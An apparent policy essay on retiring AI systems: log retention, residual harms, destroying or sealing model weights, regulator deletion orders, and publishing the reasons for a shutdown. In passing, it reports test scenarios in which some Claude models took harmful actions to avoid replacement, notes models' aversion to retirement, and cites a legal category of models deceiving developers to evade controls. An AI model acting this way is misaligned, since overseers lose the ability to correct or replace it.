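Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with this rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications.

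Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that would send it only a narrowly defined safety signal, without the underlying prompts or answers.

These designs protect confidential data well but make a shutdown harder to investigate. The AI Act's duties apply only to logs that a company controls, and a hold on the developer might not cover logs that its customers store. Investigators would have to approach each customer separately, and a customer that had misused the model would have a strong incentive to erase its copy first. Developers could reduce this problem by contractually requiring customers to stop deleting logs when a model is suspended. The developer would have nothing to preserve for customers with zero data retention.

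### Closing the records properly

People need notice before an organisation erases anything. The agency should announce the closure, as the Australian standard requires, and tell applicants which records it will keep and why, when it will erase the rest, and how to object. A message inside the benefits assistant is not enough, because someone it refused a year ago has no reason to log in. The agency needs to write to these people before it erases their contact details.

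Applicants should also be able to export their data. They can request a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The GDPR's right to data portability would not help them much, because it does not cover data that a public body needs for its official tasks. The agency would save itself work by providing a download that includes the conversation, the mark and the final decision. It should still keep its own copy of the decision, since families may lose theirs and a court may want to compare the two.

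The agency should move the records it keeps into an archive that few people can open. Anthropic's arrangement, with approved reviewers and an access log that they cannot alter, would also suit a decommissioned system. The caseworkers who used the assistant and the managers who bought it should not be able to change or delete its records.

The agency can also pseudonymise the archive by replacing each name and address with a code and having someone else, such as an ombudsman, hold the list that links codes to people. Researchers can then count wrong refusals without learning who the families are, and the ombudsman can retrieve a family's record if the family appeals. Pseudonymised data are still personal data under the GDPR, so the agency must still set an end date for keeping them. Pseudonymisation works better for decision records than for conversations, because someone who wrote about a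 named landlord and a child's rare illness may be easy to identify even after their own name is removed.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on AI systems that process personal data, advises technical teams to identify every place where the data to be erased are stored, including backups, test environments and training datasets. A trained model may also retain personal data in its weights, which affects how safe the model is to store. Before erasing anything, the team should check for outstanding requests from individuals and for regulatory holds.

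The chapter recommends overwriting the storage or using cryptographic erasure, in which an organisation encrypts the data and later destroys the key. Without the key, nobody can read any of the copies, including those in old backups. If the agency uses one key for the whole archive, it can only erase everyone's records at once. Giving each family a separate key lets the agency erase one family's records and keep another's for a court case, but it then has thousands of keys to protect.

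The team should record what it deleted, when, and who authorised it, and obtain a certificate of destruction from any outside company that did the work. The record should list the deleted data by batch, not by person, or it will become another store of personal data. It cannot prove that nobody made another copy, but it does show whether the agency deleted the logs on a routine schedule or soon after an event such as a press enquiry.

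### What a closed system leaves behind

Careful handling of the logs does not remove the system's effects from other records. If the assistant marked a family as suspicious, that mark may now be in the payment software, the fraud team's files and a caseworker's notes. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives the name "debris" to what remains in an organisation after it withdraws an AI system. He distinguishes six kinds and offers a question to identify each:

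| Kind of debris | Question to identify it | Example at the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, whether or not the system affected them? | Eligible families stop applying |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for repairing the harm? | The agency and the developer each refer complaints to the other |
| Capability | Could staff do the original task competently today? | New caseworkers have never assessed an application unaided |
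| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Old "likely ineligible" marks remain in family files |
| Procedure | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Staff still put applications in three piles |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | A family is still in debt after a wrong refusal |

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag applications that might be fraudulent, with dual nationality counted as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The financial damage indirectly led youth-protection services to remove children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government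 reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments.

The case shows reasons both to keep records and to delete them. The inquiry reported in December 2020, seven years after the algorithm's first use. If the authority had kept logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum, it could have erased its 2013 logs before the end of 2014. However, the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021, partly because its systems still listed about 1.4 million people as dual nationals in 2018, four years after it should have erased that information. Some families needed the record of how the authority had used their nationality, but the authority had no good reason to keep nationality in its working files.

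### Frimpong's protocol

Frimpong proposes a decommissioning protocol with thirteen steps, numbered 0 to 12. For each step he lists evidence that an auditor could check.

| Step | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what triggers withdrawal, and signs the authorisation |
| 1 | Freezes the "decision footprint": outputs, decision logs, alerts, data snapshots and a timeline from decisions to actions |
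| 2 | Documents what the system was for and how people actually used it |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses |
| 4 | Audits its data for contamination |
| 5 | Looks for routines that still depend on the system |
| 6 | Assesses whether staff have lost skills |
| 7 | Assesses lost trust and continuing unfairness |
| 8 | Provides appeals and redress for past decisions |
| 9 | Names an officer responsible for the remaining risk |
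| 10 | Corrects data and procedures, and retrains staff |
| 11 | Communicates the failures and changes to the public |
| 12 | Archives the lessons and updates its purchasing and audit rules |

The order of steps 1, 4 and 10 lets the welfare agency preserve the families' evidence in a sealed copy before it cleans the files that staff use. If the agency removed every "likely ineligible" mark first, it would destroy that evidence, and if it left the marks in place, caseworkers would still see them and might rely on them. The audit in step 4 has to trace each mark into other systems and into any dataset that the agency might use to train a replacement. Article 19 of the GDPR also requires the agency to tell others who received personal data when it corrects or erases them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

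The appeals process needs to stay open after the system shuts down, because some people may first learn of a wrong decision from the shutdown announcement. Frimpong asks for an appeals channel, a timetable for resolving cases and a report when the process closes. The agency also needs to keep the relevant decision records until the appeal period has ended and it has resolved the last case, so that families have evidence to base their appeals on. If families have three years to appeal, for example, the agency needs to keep the records for at least three years.

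The protocol is less helpful on privacy. Step 1 calls for a broad archive and step 4 for a data retention plan, but Frimpong does not explain how long to keep the frozen records or what to do if a family wants its records erased. An agency that followed step 1 without a time limit could breach the GDPR.

The protocol is also a proposal that has not been tested in the field. The Dutch case shows that debris can be serious, but it doesn't show that these thirteen steps would have reduced it. Much of the evidence in that case also came from outside investigations. Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, since it requires them to document their own failures while their competitors stay silent. He therefore wants regulators or large buyers to impose it, with some legal protection for candid disclosure. A government could start by writing the freeze and the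 appeals period into its next contract for a benefits tool, since the developer is more likely to agree to them before the sale.

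## Keeping or destroying the model itself

After the welfare agency closes its screening tool for good, the model weights still exist, and anyone with a copy can restart it. Someone therefore has to decide whether to keep the weights.

### Two views of a stored model

One view is that a model too dangerous to run is also too dangerous to store. Someone can steal the weights, and a company that buys the developer may put the model back into service. Security also has to hold for as long as the developer keeps the weights, and a 1% annual chance of theft would add up to about 18% over twenty years.

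Others argue for keeping the weights because they are evidence. The logs show that the tool refused a particular family, but an expert needs the weights to resubmit that family's application with only the postcode changed and see whether the mark changes. Retraining the tool on the same data would not replace this test, because training involves random choices and the new model would make slightly different mistakes. Researchers may also have better methods for studying the model in five years, and the shutdown may have been a mistake. Anthropic was able to bring Fable 5 back in July 2026 only because it still had the weights.

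Nobody can undo a theft, and nobody can recover the exact model after a complete deletion, so caution alone does not settle the matter. Let q be the chance in a given year that someone steals or misuses the stored weights, H the harm that would follow, and B the value of keeping them for that year. Destroying them makes sense when

q × H > B

A thief would gain little from the benefits tool. If q is 1% and H is £100,000, the expected cost of storage is £1,000 a year, and the evidence is worth far more than that to families with pending appeals. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, H might be £100 billion. Even if q were 1 in 10,000, the expected cost would be £10 million a year, and few research projects on a closed model would be worth that much.

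### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models, though because of how the companies obtained their data and not because of what the models could do. The best-known case is the 2021 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived its users, whose photos it used to develop face recognition. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

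| What Everalbum had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Numerical descriptions of faces, unless the user had expressly consented | 90 days |
| Any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information | 90 days |

The words "in part" in the order meant that a model had to be destroyed even if most of its training data came from elsewhere.

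Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement for each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury, and report on its compliance after a year. The FTC could also demand further records within 10 days, interview staff who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer. But the order contains no technical test of whether the models had been deleted, so the FTC relied mainly on the company's fear of a perjury charge.

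The order let Everalbum keep a model if another legal duty required it to, such as a rule on preserving evidence for a lawsuit. Everalbum then had to tell the FTC exactly what it was keeping and under which law. Within 30 days of that duty ending, it had to swear that it had destroyed the model.

According to JOLT Digest, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier settlements without having to give up models built on improperly obtained data, and FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction". Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the FTC requires deletion of algorithms because they are products of the data a company fed them, so deleting only the data would leave the company with the benefit.

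The FTC used the remedy again in a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that they collected the children's personal information without parental permission. Under a settlement that a court approved in March 2022, the companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the terms for the algorithms, which match Everalbum's: a 90-day deadline, a sworn statement, and a definition that covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's information.

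South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) made a similar order in January 2025. The payment company Kakao Pay had sent customer data to another payment company, Alipay, which used it to build a model for Apple. The model scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for App Store purchases. The PIPC (2025) found that about 40 million people's data had gone abroad without proper consent, including data on Android users, who had no use for the service. It fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model in order to "address the root cause" of the violations.

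The PIPC's announcement gives no deadline for the destruction and no way of checking it. In December 2025 the commission reviewed 108 of its orders and recommendations that had fallen due in the first half of the year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reports that companies had complied with 103 of them "or have submitted implementation plans", so the total includes plans as well as finished work. The article does not mention Alipay's model.

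Kakao Pay sued over the sanctions against it and lost. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Seoul court agreed that users had not consented to this use of their data. The ruling supports the ground for destroying the model, but the case did not concern the order to Alipay. Kakao Pay's lawyers were considering an appeal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*.

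Orders to delete a model are still unusual. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, notes that the FTC has required model deletion only occasionally, while European privacy regulators have so far focused on the underlying data.

### What these orders offer for dangerous models

A developer can train a dangerous model entirely on lawful data, in which case there is no privacy violation for a regulator to correct. An authority that wanted to destroy a model because of its abilities would therefore need a separate legal power.

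The two kinds of order also have different aims. The FTC and the PIPC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used. If a company rebuilds its model with lawful data, the regulator has succeeded. LexBlog observes that a large company might need only days or weeks to do this, and criticises the Everalbum order for burdening small firms the most. A rebuilt version of a dangerous model would be just as dangerous as the original. A deletion order would therefore have to forbid the developer from training an equivalent model. Otherwise, the developer could replace the deleted model by spending some time and computing power.

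A sworn statement is also weaker protection here. A company that secretly kept a face recognition model would have to use or sell it to make money, which could easily expose the company. A forgotten copy of a hacking model is dangerous even if the company never uses it, because someone could steal it. The person who signs the statement may believe that no copy exists.

The wording of the Everalbum order is still useful. It bound the company's successors and required notice within 14 days of a bankruptcy filing, when staff who know where the copies are may be leaving. Its exception for evidence is also worth adopting, because it lets a court keep the weights for a particular case without giving the developer an excuse to keep them indefinitely.

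### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep model weights for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model it has released publicly, and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. Storing the weights costs little, but keeping models available to the public is expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models in service.

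Anthropic gives four reasons to worry about retiring models:

- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when testers left them no other recourse.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

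The company also interviews each model before retirement, records any preferences it expresses, and stores the results with the weights, but it does not promise to act on the preferences. In February 2026 it went further for Claude Opus 3, which it had formally retired on 5 January. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use the model and others can request access, though the company does not commit to doing the same for every model. Anthropic says it remains "uncertain about the moral status of Claude and other AI models", and that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

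Developers train models on human writing, in which people usually object to dying, so a model's stated wish to continue is weak evidence that shutdown would harm it. But if there is some chance that it would, storing the model is better than deleting it in one respect, because a later generation with better evidence could still reverse the decision.

Storage does not satisfy everyone who takes model welfare seriously. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026), writing for the research group Anima Labs, objects to the way companies retire models. Starlight reports that older Claude models are often strongly averse to being retired. Newer ones are less averse, but Starlight suspects they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic and fears the effect on later models.

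These arguments concern ordinary retirement, in which a better product replaces a safe one. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic still promises to preserve models long term, and it makes no exception for a model it retires because of danger. This could have conflicted with its earlier promise to delete weights it could not protect, which it dropped in February 2026. Anthropic also hopes to make past models public again, which would need a separate safety review for a model with dangerous abilities.

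Other developers have been less explicit. In November 2025 the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to businesses and programmers who connect their own software to its models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The weights therefore still existed. A post on the company's developer forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked OpenAI to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after a model is withdrawn.

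### Why deletion is hard to prove

An inspector can watch a technician destroy a disk, but that does not prove that the disk held the only copy. Versions of the screening tool could survive in several places:

| Surviving version | Why deleting the main file misses it |
|---|---|
| Backups | Storage systems copy files automatically, often to another site |
| Training checkpoints | Developers save a model at intervals during training, and a version from near the end is almost as capable |
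| Fine-tuned versions | Someone has trained the model further for another task, which changes its numbers and usually its name |
| Customers' copies | An agency that installed the tool on its own machines controls those machines |
| Models trained on its outputs | Another company can train a model to imitate the tool's answers without ever having the weights |

Even a careful search can fail if there are many copies. Suppose the developer has a 98% chance of finding and erasing each one. The chance of erasing them all is then about 78% with 12 copies and 45% with 40.

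Inspectors can search for exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes each computed from a whole file. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the search would miss every fine-tuned version. Inspectors could instead ask a suspect model the same unusual questions as the original and compare their answers. That requires access to the suspect model and a saved record of the original's answers.

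The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. The Everalbum definition might cover an imitation, because its maker developed it partly, if indirectly, from the same data. But the order bound only Everalbum and people working with it who had notice of the order, so an order like it would not bind an independent company in another country.

Better evidence has to come from before the shutdown. If the developer logs every copy from the first day of training, inspectors can check that log against storage and network records. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, and a transfer that large should be visible in the records unless someone has deleted the evidence of it. The developer could also keep every stored copy encrypted and destroy the key at shutdown, leaving those copies unreadable. However, the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs, and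 an insider could copy them then. These measures can make a hidden copy unlikely, but they cannot prove that none exists.

### Why unlearning is a weak substitute

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a model while leaving the rest intact. If it worked well, it would be an attractive compromise between keeping a model and destroying it. Everalbum could have removed the influence of the disputed photos and kept its models, and a developer could remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from a chatbot and keep it in service.

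The dependable way to make a model unlearn chosen data is to train it again from the beginning without that data. For a large model this is slow and expensive, and it produces a new model, so the developer still has to decide what to do with the old weights. Faster methods adjust the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to govern machine learning, calls unlearning a "partial yet incomplete" answer to managing a model after release. It also notes that people often leave out the last stage of a model's life, its retirement.

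The faster unlearning methods may hide knowledge without removing it. For example, a model might answer 80% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses correctly before unlearning and 25% afterwards, no better than guessing among four options. If testers then train it briefly on harmless biology texts that do not contain the answers, and its score returns to 70%, the model must have kept most of the knowledge. Testers who only asked it questions would have missed this. An authority should therefore require testers to try to restore the ability, at least as hard as a determined thief would.

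When the danger is a skill such as hacking, nobody can list the data that produced it the way a regulator can list the photos that Everalbum should not have used. The skill comes from general knowledge of software, which the model also needs to find and fix flaws. If the developer removed enough of that knowledge to make the model safe, customers might have little reason to use it.

Unlearning can still be worthwhile as one of several mitigations for a model in service, but it is a poor reason to treat stored weights as harmless, because a thief would have unlimited time to retrain them.

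### Openly released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot decommission the model in any useful sense. It can end its own service, delete its own copy, ask websites to remove theirs and warn users, but it cannot disable copies on other people's machines. If 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can publish the model again.

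Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, adds that old models become easier to misuse because people keep finding ways around safeguards that nobody is updating. How much this matters depends on the danger. Most of the software flaws that a hacking model can find today will have fixes in a few years, so it should become less useful to attackers. Mcmurchie argues that biological dangers will not fade like this.

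Open release also has benefits when a model is shut down. A hospital with its own copy cannot lose the service overnight because of a dispute between a developer and a government, and independent researchers keep the evidence even if the developer would rather destroy it. Many companies support open weights for broader reasons. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending them (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, but days later Anthropic joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

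Opposing a blanket ban on open models is reasonable, since most pose little risk and a ban would sacrifice the benefits of all of them. But a rule that relies on withdrawing a model after release cannot work for the few that are dangerous. Their developers have to show before release that the risk is tolerable, given that some users will remove the safeguards.

### Sealed storage with several key-holders

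A developer that still controls a model's weights has an option between ordinary storage and destruction. It can encrypt the weights, store them offline and divide the key among several organisations, so that no single organisation can decrypt them.

Secret sharing does this with geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but one holder alone cannot, because lines in every direction pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and they can require three or more holders by using a curve instead of a line.

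The number of holders needed involves a trade-off between theft and loss. Suppose that over the storage period each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share and a separate 5% chance of having it stolen:

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, all needed | Less than 0.0001% | 23% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

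Requiring any three of five holders is much safer in both respects than relying on one. The figures assume that the holders fail independently, so they overstate the safety if all five use the same security company or one government can compel three of them. For a dangerous model, the holders might be the developer, the safety authority, a court, a university laboratory and an auditor. The choice of holders should prevent the developer from restarting the model with two friendly partners and the authority from taking it for the state's own use.

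Sealing the weights does not affect copies elsewhere, so the developer has to search for them as thoroughly as it would before a deletion. Sealing also does not protect the weights while somebody is studying them, because the holders must unlock the file first. They should unlock it only in an isolated facility and let researchers take away their results but not the weights.

The arrangement also needs money and an end date. Anthropic's promise lasts as long as the company does, so it doesn't cover what happens to the weights if the company fails. A developer closing a dangerous model could pay for the storage in advance and name who takes over its share of the key. For the benefits tool, the holders could destroy the weights once the last family's appeal is over. For a hacking model, they could review the danger each year, since it may shrink as companies fix the flaws the model can find.

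A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is the hardest case, because the danger may outlast any institution guarding it. Unless investigators have a specific need for the weights that nothing else can meet, the holders should destroy them, and should set the date before sealing the file.

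## Publishing the reasons for a shutdown

People harmed by an AI system cannot inspect its sealed weights or archived logs. When an organisation stops using a screening tool, families the tool refused and other agencies that still use it depend on what the organisation publishes. Often it publishes only that the service has ended.

Supporters of publication expect it to do four things:

- let people whom the system harmed find out and seek redress;
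- warn others who use the same system;
- expose weak or political grounds for the decision;
- build a record that helps people write better rules.

The evidence for these benefits is uneven, partly because organisations so rarely publish their reasons.

### Homeland Security's inventory of July 2026

The US Department of Homeland Security updated its public list of AI uses in July 2026, three months after the federal deadline to fix or stop high-impact systems. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had retired four uses since January:

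| Retired use | Who used it | Purpose | Previous status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Scored how likely an immigrant was to abscond | High-impact; in use since February 2019 |
| Résumé screening | ICE | Helped to screen job applicants | High-impact; first deployed in January 2026 |
| FLIR 280 HD | Coast Guard | Detected people in distress in the water | High-impact; operational since September 2024, though the previous inventory called it a pilot |
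| Source code tool | Customs and Border Protection | Helped to develop software | Not high-impact; not yet deployed |

ICE used Hurricane Score to assign scores from one to five to people living in the community while their immigration cases proceed. Fortune (2024) reports that the score took account of a person's past violations, time in the supervision programme and travel documents, and that officers considered it alongside other information. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that the score also reflected how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. Closer supervision could therefore raise a person's score, which could in turn justify even closer supervision.

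FedScoop reports no official reason for any of the four retirements, and the department did not respond to its questions. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. Other possible reasons are that ICE failed to meet the requirements by the April deadline, replaced the score with another tool, or decided that the score was not AI. The department has reclassified uses this way before. *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* (Shah, 2025) examined an earlier inventory and found that some uses marked "retired" had ended, while others had only lost the label "AI".

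The department gave no reasons for these retirements, so nobody outside it can tell whether they resulted from the federal stop rule or were ordinary turnover. Three of the four systems were high-impact, and the department retired them in the months around the deadline. If the rule did prompt the retirements, they could be the best evidence so far that it works.

The department also deleted its entry for AskTSA, which had helped staff at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to sort queries and summarise customers' concerns since December 2024. OMB requires agencies to list a closed use as retired before dropping it, so the deletion should have a reason other than a shutdown, but the department did not give one.

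In two other entries, the department erased information about safeguards when it changed a system's status. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no justification and removed the risk information it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence-plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". ICE did not explain what had changed to justify the pilot exemption. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained to FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" whenever the department lowers its view of a system's risk.

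Some of the changes were improvements. The department gave a written reason for downgrading a visa database and raised a TSA screening tool to high-impact. It also disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

Readers can find most of these changes only by comparing the January and July inventories, so agencies should keep old versions online and publish a list of changes. Even then, readers would see only the systems the department chose to list. Mackler reports that ICE's internal records listed about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. ICE could have closed any of the unlisted tools without a public record.

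### Redress does not follow automatically

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) found that, in most cases, organisations that abandoned an algorithm after using it did not revisit their past decisions. The researchers studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and built a timeline of each from news reports, court documents and other public sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms in at least one place. Oregon, for example, stopped using an algorithm that screened reports of child abuse, but the researchers found no sign that the state reopened closed investigations.

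In 2020, British exam boards withdrew all the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments. The students could protest together because they knew about the algorithm and received their results at the same time. People who are given secret risk scores do not have that advantage.

People harmed by a system may know why it was shut down and still not be compensated. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people after an algorithm severely cut their home care, while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, many victims were still waiting for compensation after a parliamentary inquiry had published its findings. A shutdown notice therefore needs to give people a way to appeal, and someone has to pay for the appeals.

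### Warnings work better with evidence

The Los Angeles police and the city of Palo Alto both publicly dropped PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen. Public records later showed that its maker still had contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles stopped using the software. Another company acquired some of its technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of it.

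Gender Shades, a published audit that measured how the accuracy of commercial face recognition varied by race and gender, had more influence. Johnson and colleagues found that many organisations cited it when they suspended sales or use of the technology. These two cases do not prove that evidence explains the difference, since there was also a large campaign against face recognition. Still, a police chief can more easily dismiss another city's cancellation as local politics than dismiss a measured error rate.

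Warnings also need readers who have a duty to act on them. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) recommends that any public body planning an automated system examine how similar systems failed and publicly explain how it will avoid the same problems. If this were required and the welfare agency published a notice about its screening tool, the next agency considering buying the tool would have to respond to the notice.

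### Checking the grounds

Publishing the reasons for a decision to shut down a system or keep it running lets outsiders challenge that decision. The US government published no reason for its June 2026 directive against Anthropic.

However, an official with a political motive can always publish a respectable reason instead. Saying that a tool was not accurate enough is useful only if the official also publishes its measured accuracy and the accuracy required. An outside review is better. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an outside review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and the findings informed its decision to drop the system.

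### What studies of cancelled systems found

Redden and colleagues, at a research group called the Data Justice Lab, found 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked experts for examples, searched media and government documents, and then studied 12 cases in depth, interviewing 23 people. The systems included simple automated rules as well as AI. These were the most common factors in the decisions, and a system could have several:

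| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Someone took legal action | 19 |
| Government had concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |

Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into full use. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on face recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Among the 31, critical media coverage played a part in 17 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. But the researchers could find only publicly documented cancellations, so their sample over-represents those that journalists and courts had examined.

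Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, show how large this bias could be. They took 91 cases of abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI incidents and gathered 17 more cases by surveying people who build or manage AI. In five of the survey cases, the organisation had continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped. Ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of the 91 public cases but only three of the 17 survey cases. Shortages of money, staff or computing power were a factor in four of the public cases and nine of the survey cases.

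Part of the difference comes from timing, since about 85% of the public cases were abandoned after deployment, while many in the survey ended earlier. The survey is also very small. Even so, anyone who wrote rules using only the public cases would probably prepare for scandals and neglect systems that become dangerous because their operators can no longer afford to maintain them.

Neither study counts how often organisations tried and failed to reduce a risk, which would be the most useful figure for a rule about unmitigable risk. Johnson and colleagues report that many organisations tried to repair an algorithm before abandoning it, but that relatively few explained their decision publicly.

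### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's reason for abandoning an experimental hiring tool did become public. The tool, developed between 2014 and 2017, gave job applicants one to five stars based on patterns in ten years of the company's hiring. Most of the people Amazon had hired were men, especially in technical jobs, and the model learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon ended the project after concluding that it could not reliably correct the bias. This is a rare documented case of a company judging such a risk unmitigable.

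The public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool because Reuters reported on it in 2018. Frimpong points out that nobody independently audited the tool and that Amazon has not published a review of what happened afterwards. Recruiters reportedly looked at its ratings but did not rely on them alone, and a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. Outsiders do not know how many women lost an interview because of the tool, or whether recruiters kept any habits they learned from it. Frimpong calls any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring an inference.

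A woman whom Amazon rejected for a job in 2016 would know that its hiring tool was biased, but not whether the tool had affected her application. Someone who applied to ICE in early 2026 knows even less, because ICE has not explained why it retired its résumé-screening tool.

### What registers and incident reports would reveal

The EU AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems. Annex VIII requires the developer to enter, and keep up to date, whether each system is on the market or in service, is no longer so, or has been recalled. A reader could therefore learn that a developer had recalled a benefits tool, but the annex does not require a reason. A public agency that uses the tool registers separately, and the information it must enter does not include whether it has stopped using the tool.

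Systems for policing, migration and border control are listed in a section of the database that only authorities can read, so a European equivalent of Hurricane Score could be shut down without the public knowing it had existed. A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 would have no entry of its own. The high-risk rules do not apply to listed uses until December 2027, so it is too early to judge from the database how well any of this works.

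California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law covers four kinds:

- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
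- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 does not list withdrawing a model among the incidents that developers must report. A developer that took a model offline before it hurt anyone would usually have nothing to report. If an incident did lead to a withdrawal, the public could not obtain the report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary containing only anonymised and combined information. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its justification within 30 days of materially changing its safety framework. It would be reasonable to require a developer to publish its reasons within the same period when it withdraws a model for safety reasons.

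Australia's standard for public bodies comes closer to what is needed, because it requires agencies to explain a closure to the people it affects. However, the Digital Transformation Agency asks them only to consider a retrospective review and does not require them to publish one.

### The case for withholding details

If a developer suspends a model because of a jailbreak, publishing the exact technique could help attackers use it on similar models. Researchers who find software flaws often give the company 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. A developer could likewise announce the type and severity of harm the jailbreak allows immediately, but keep the technique secret until other developers have had time to respond.

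Agencies also worry that people will game their systems. If the welfare agency revealed which answers its fraud detector treated as suspicious, dishonest applicants could change theirs. This reason for secrecy is much weaker once the agency has shut down the detector, unless its replacement or another agency's system uses the same signs.

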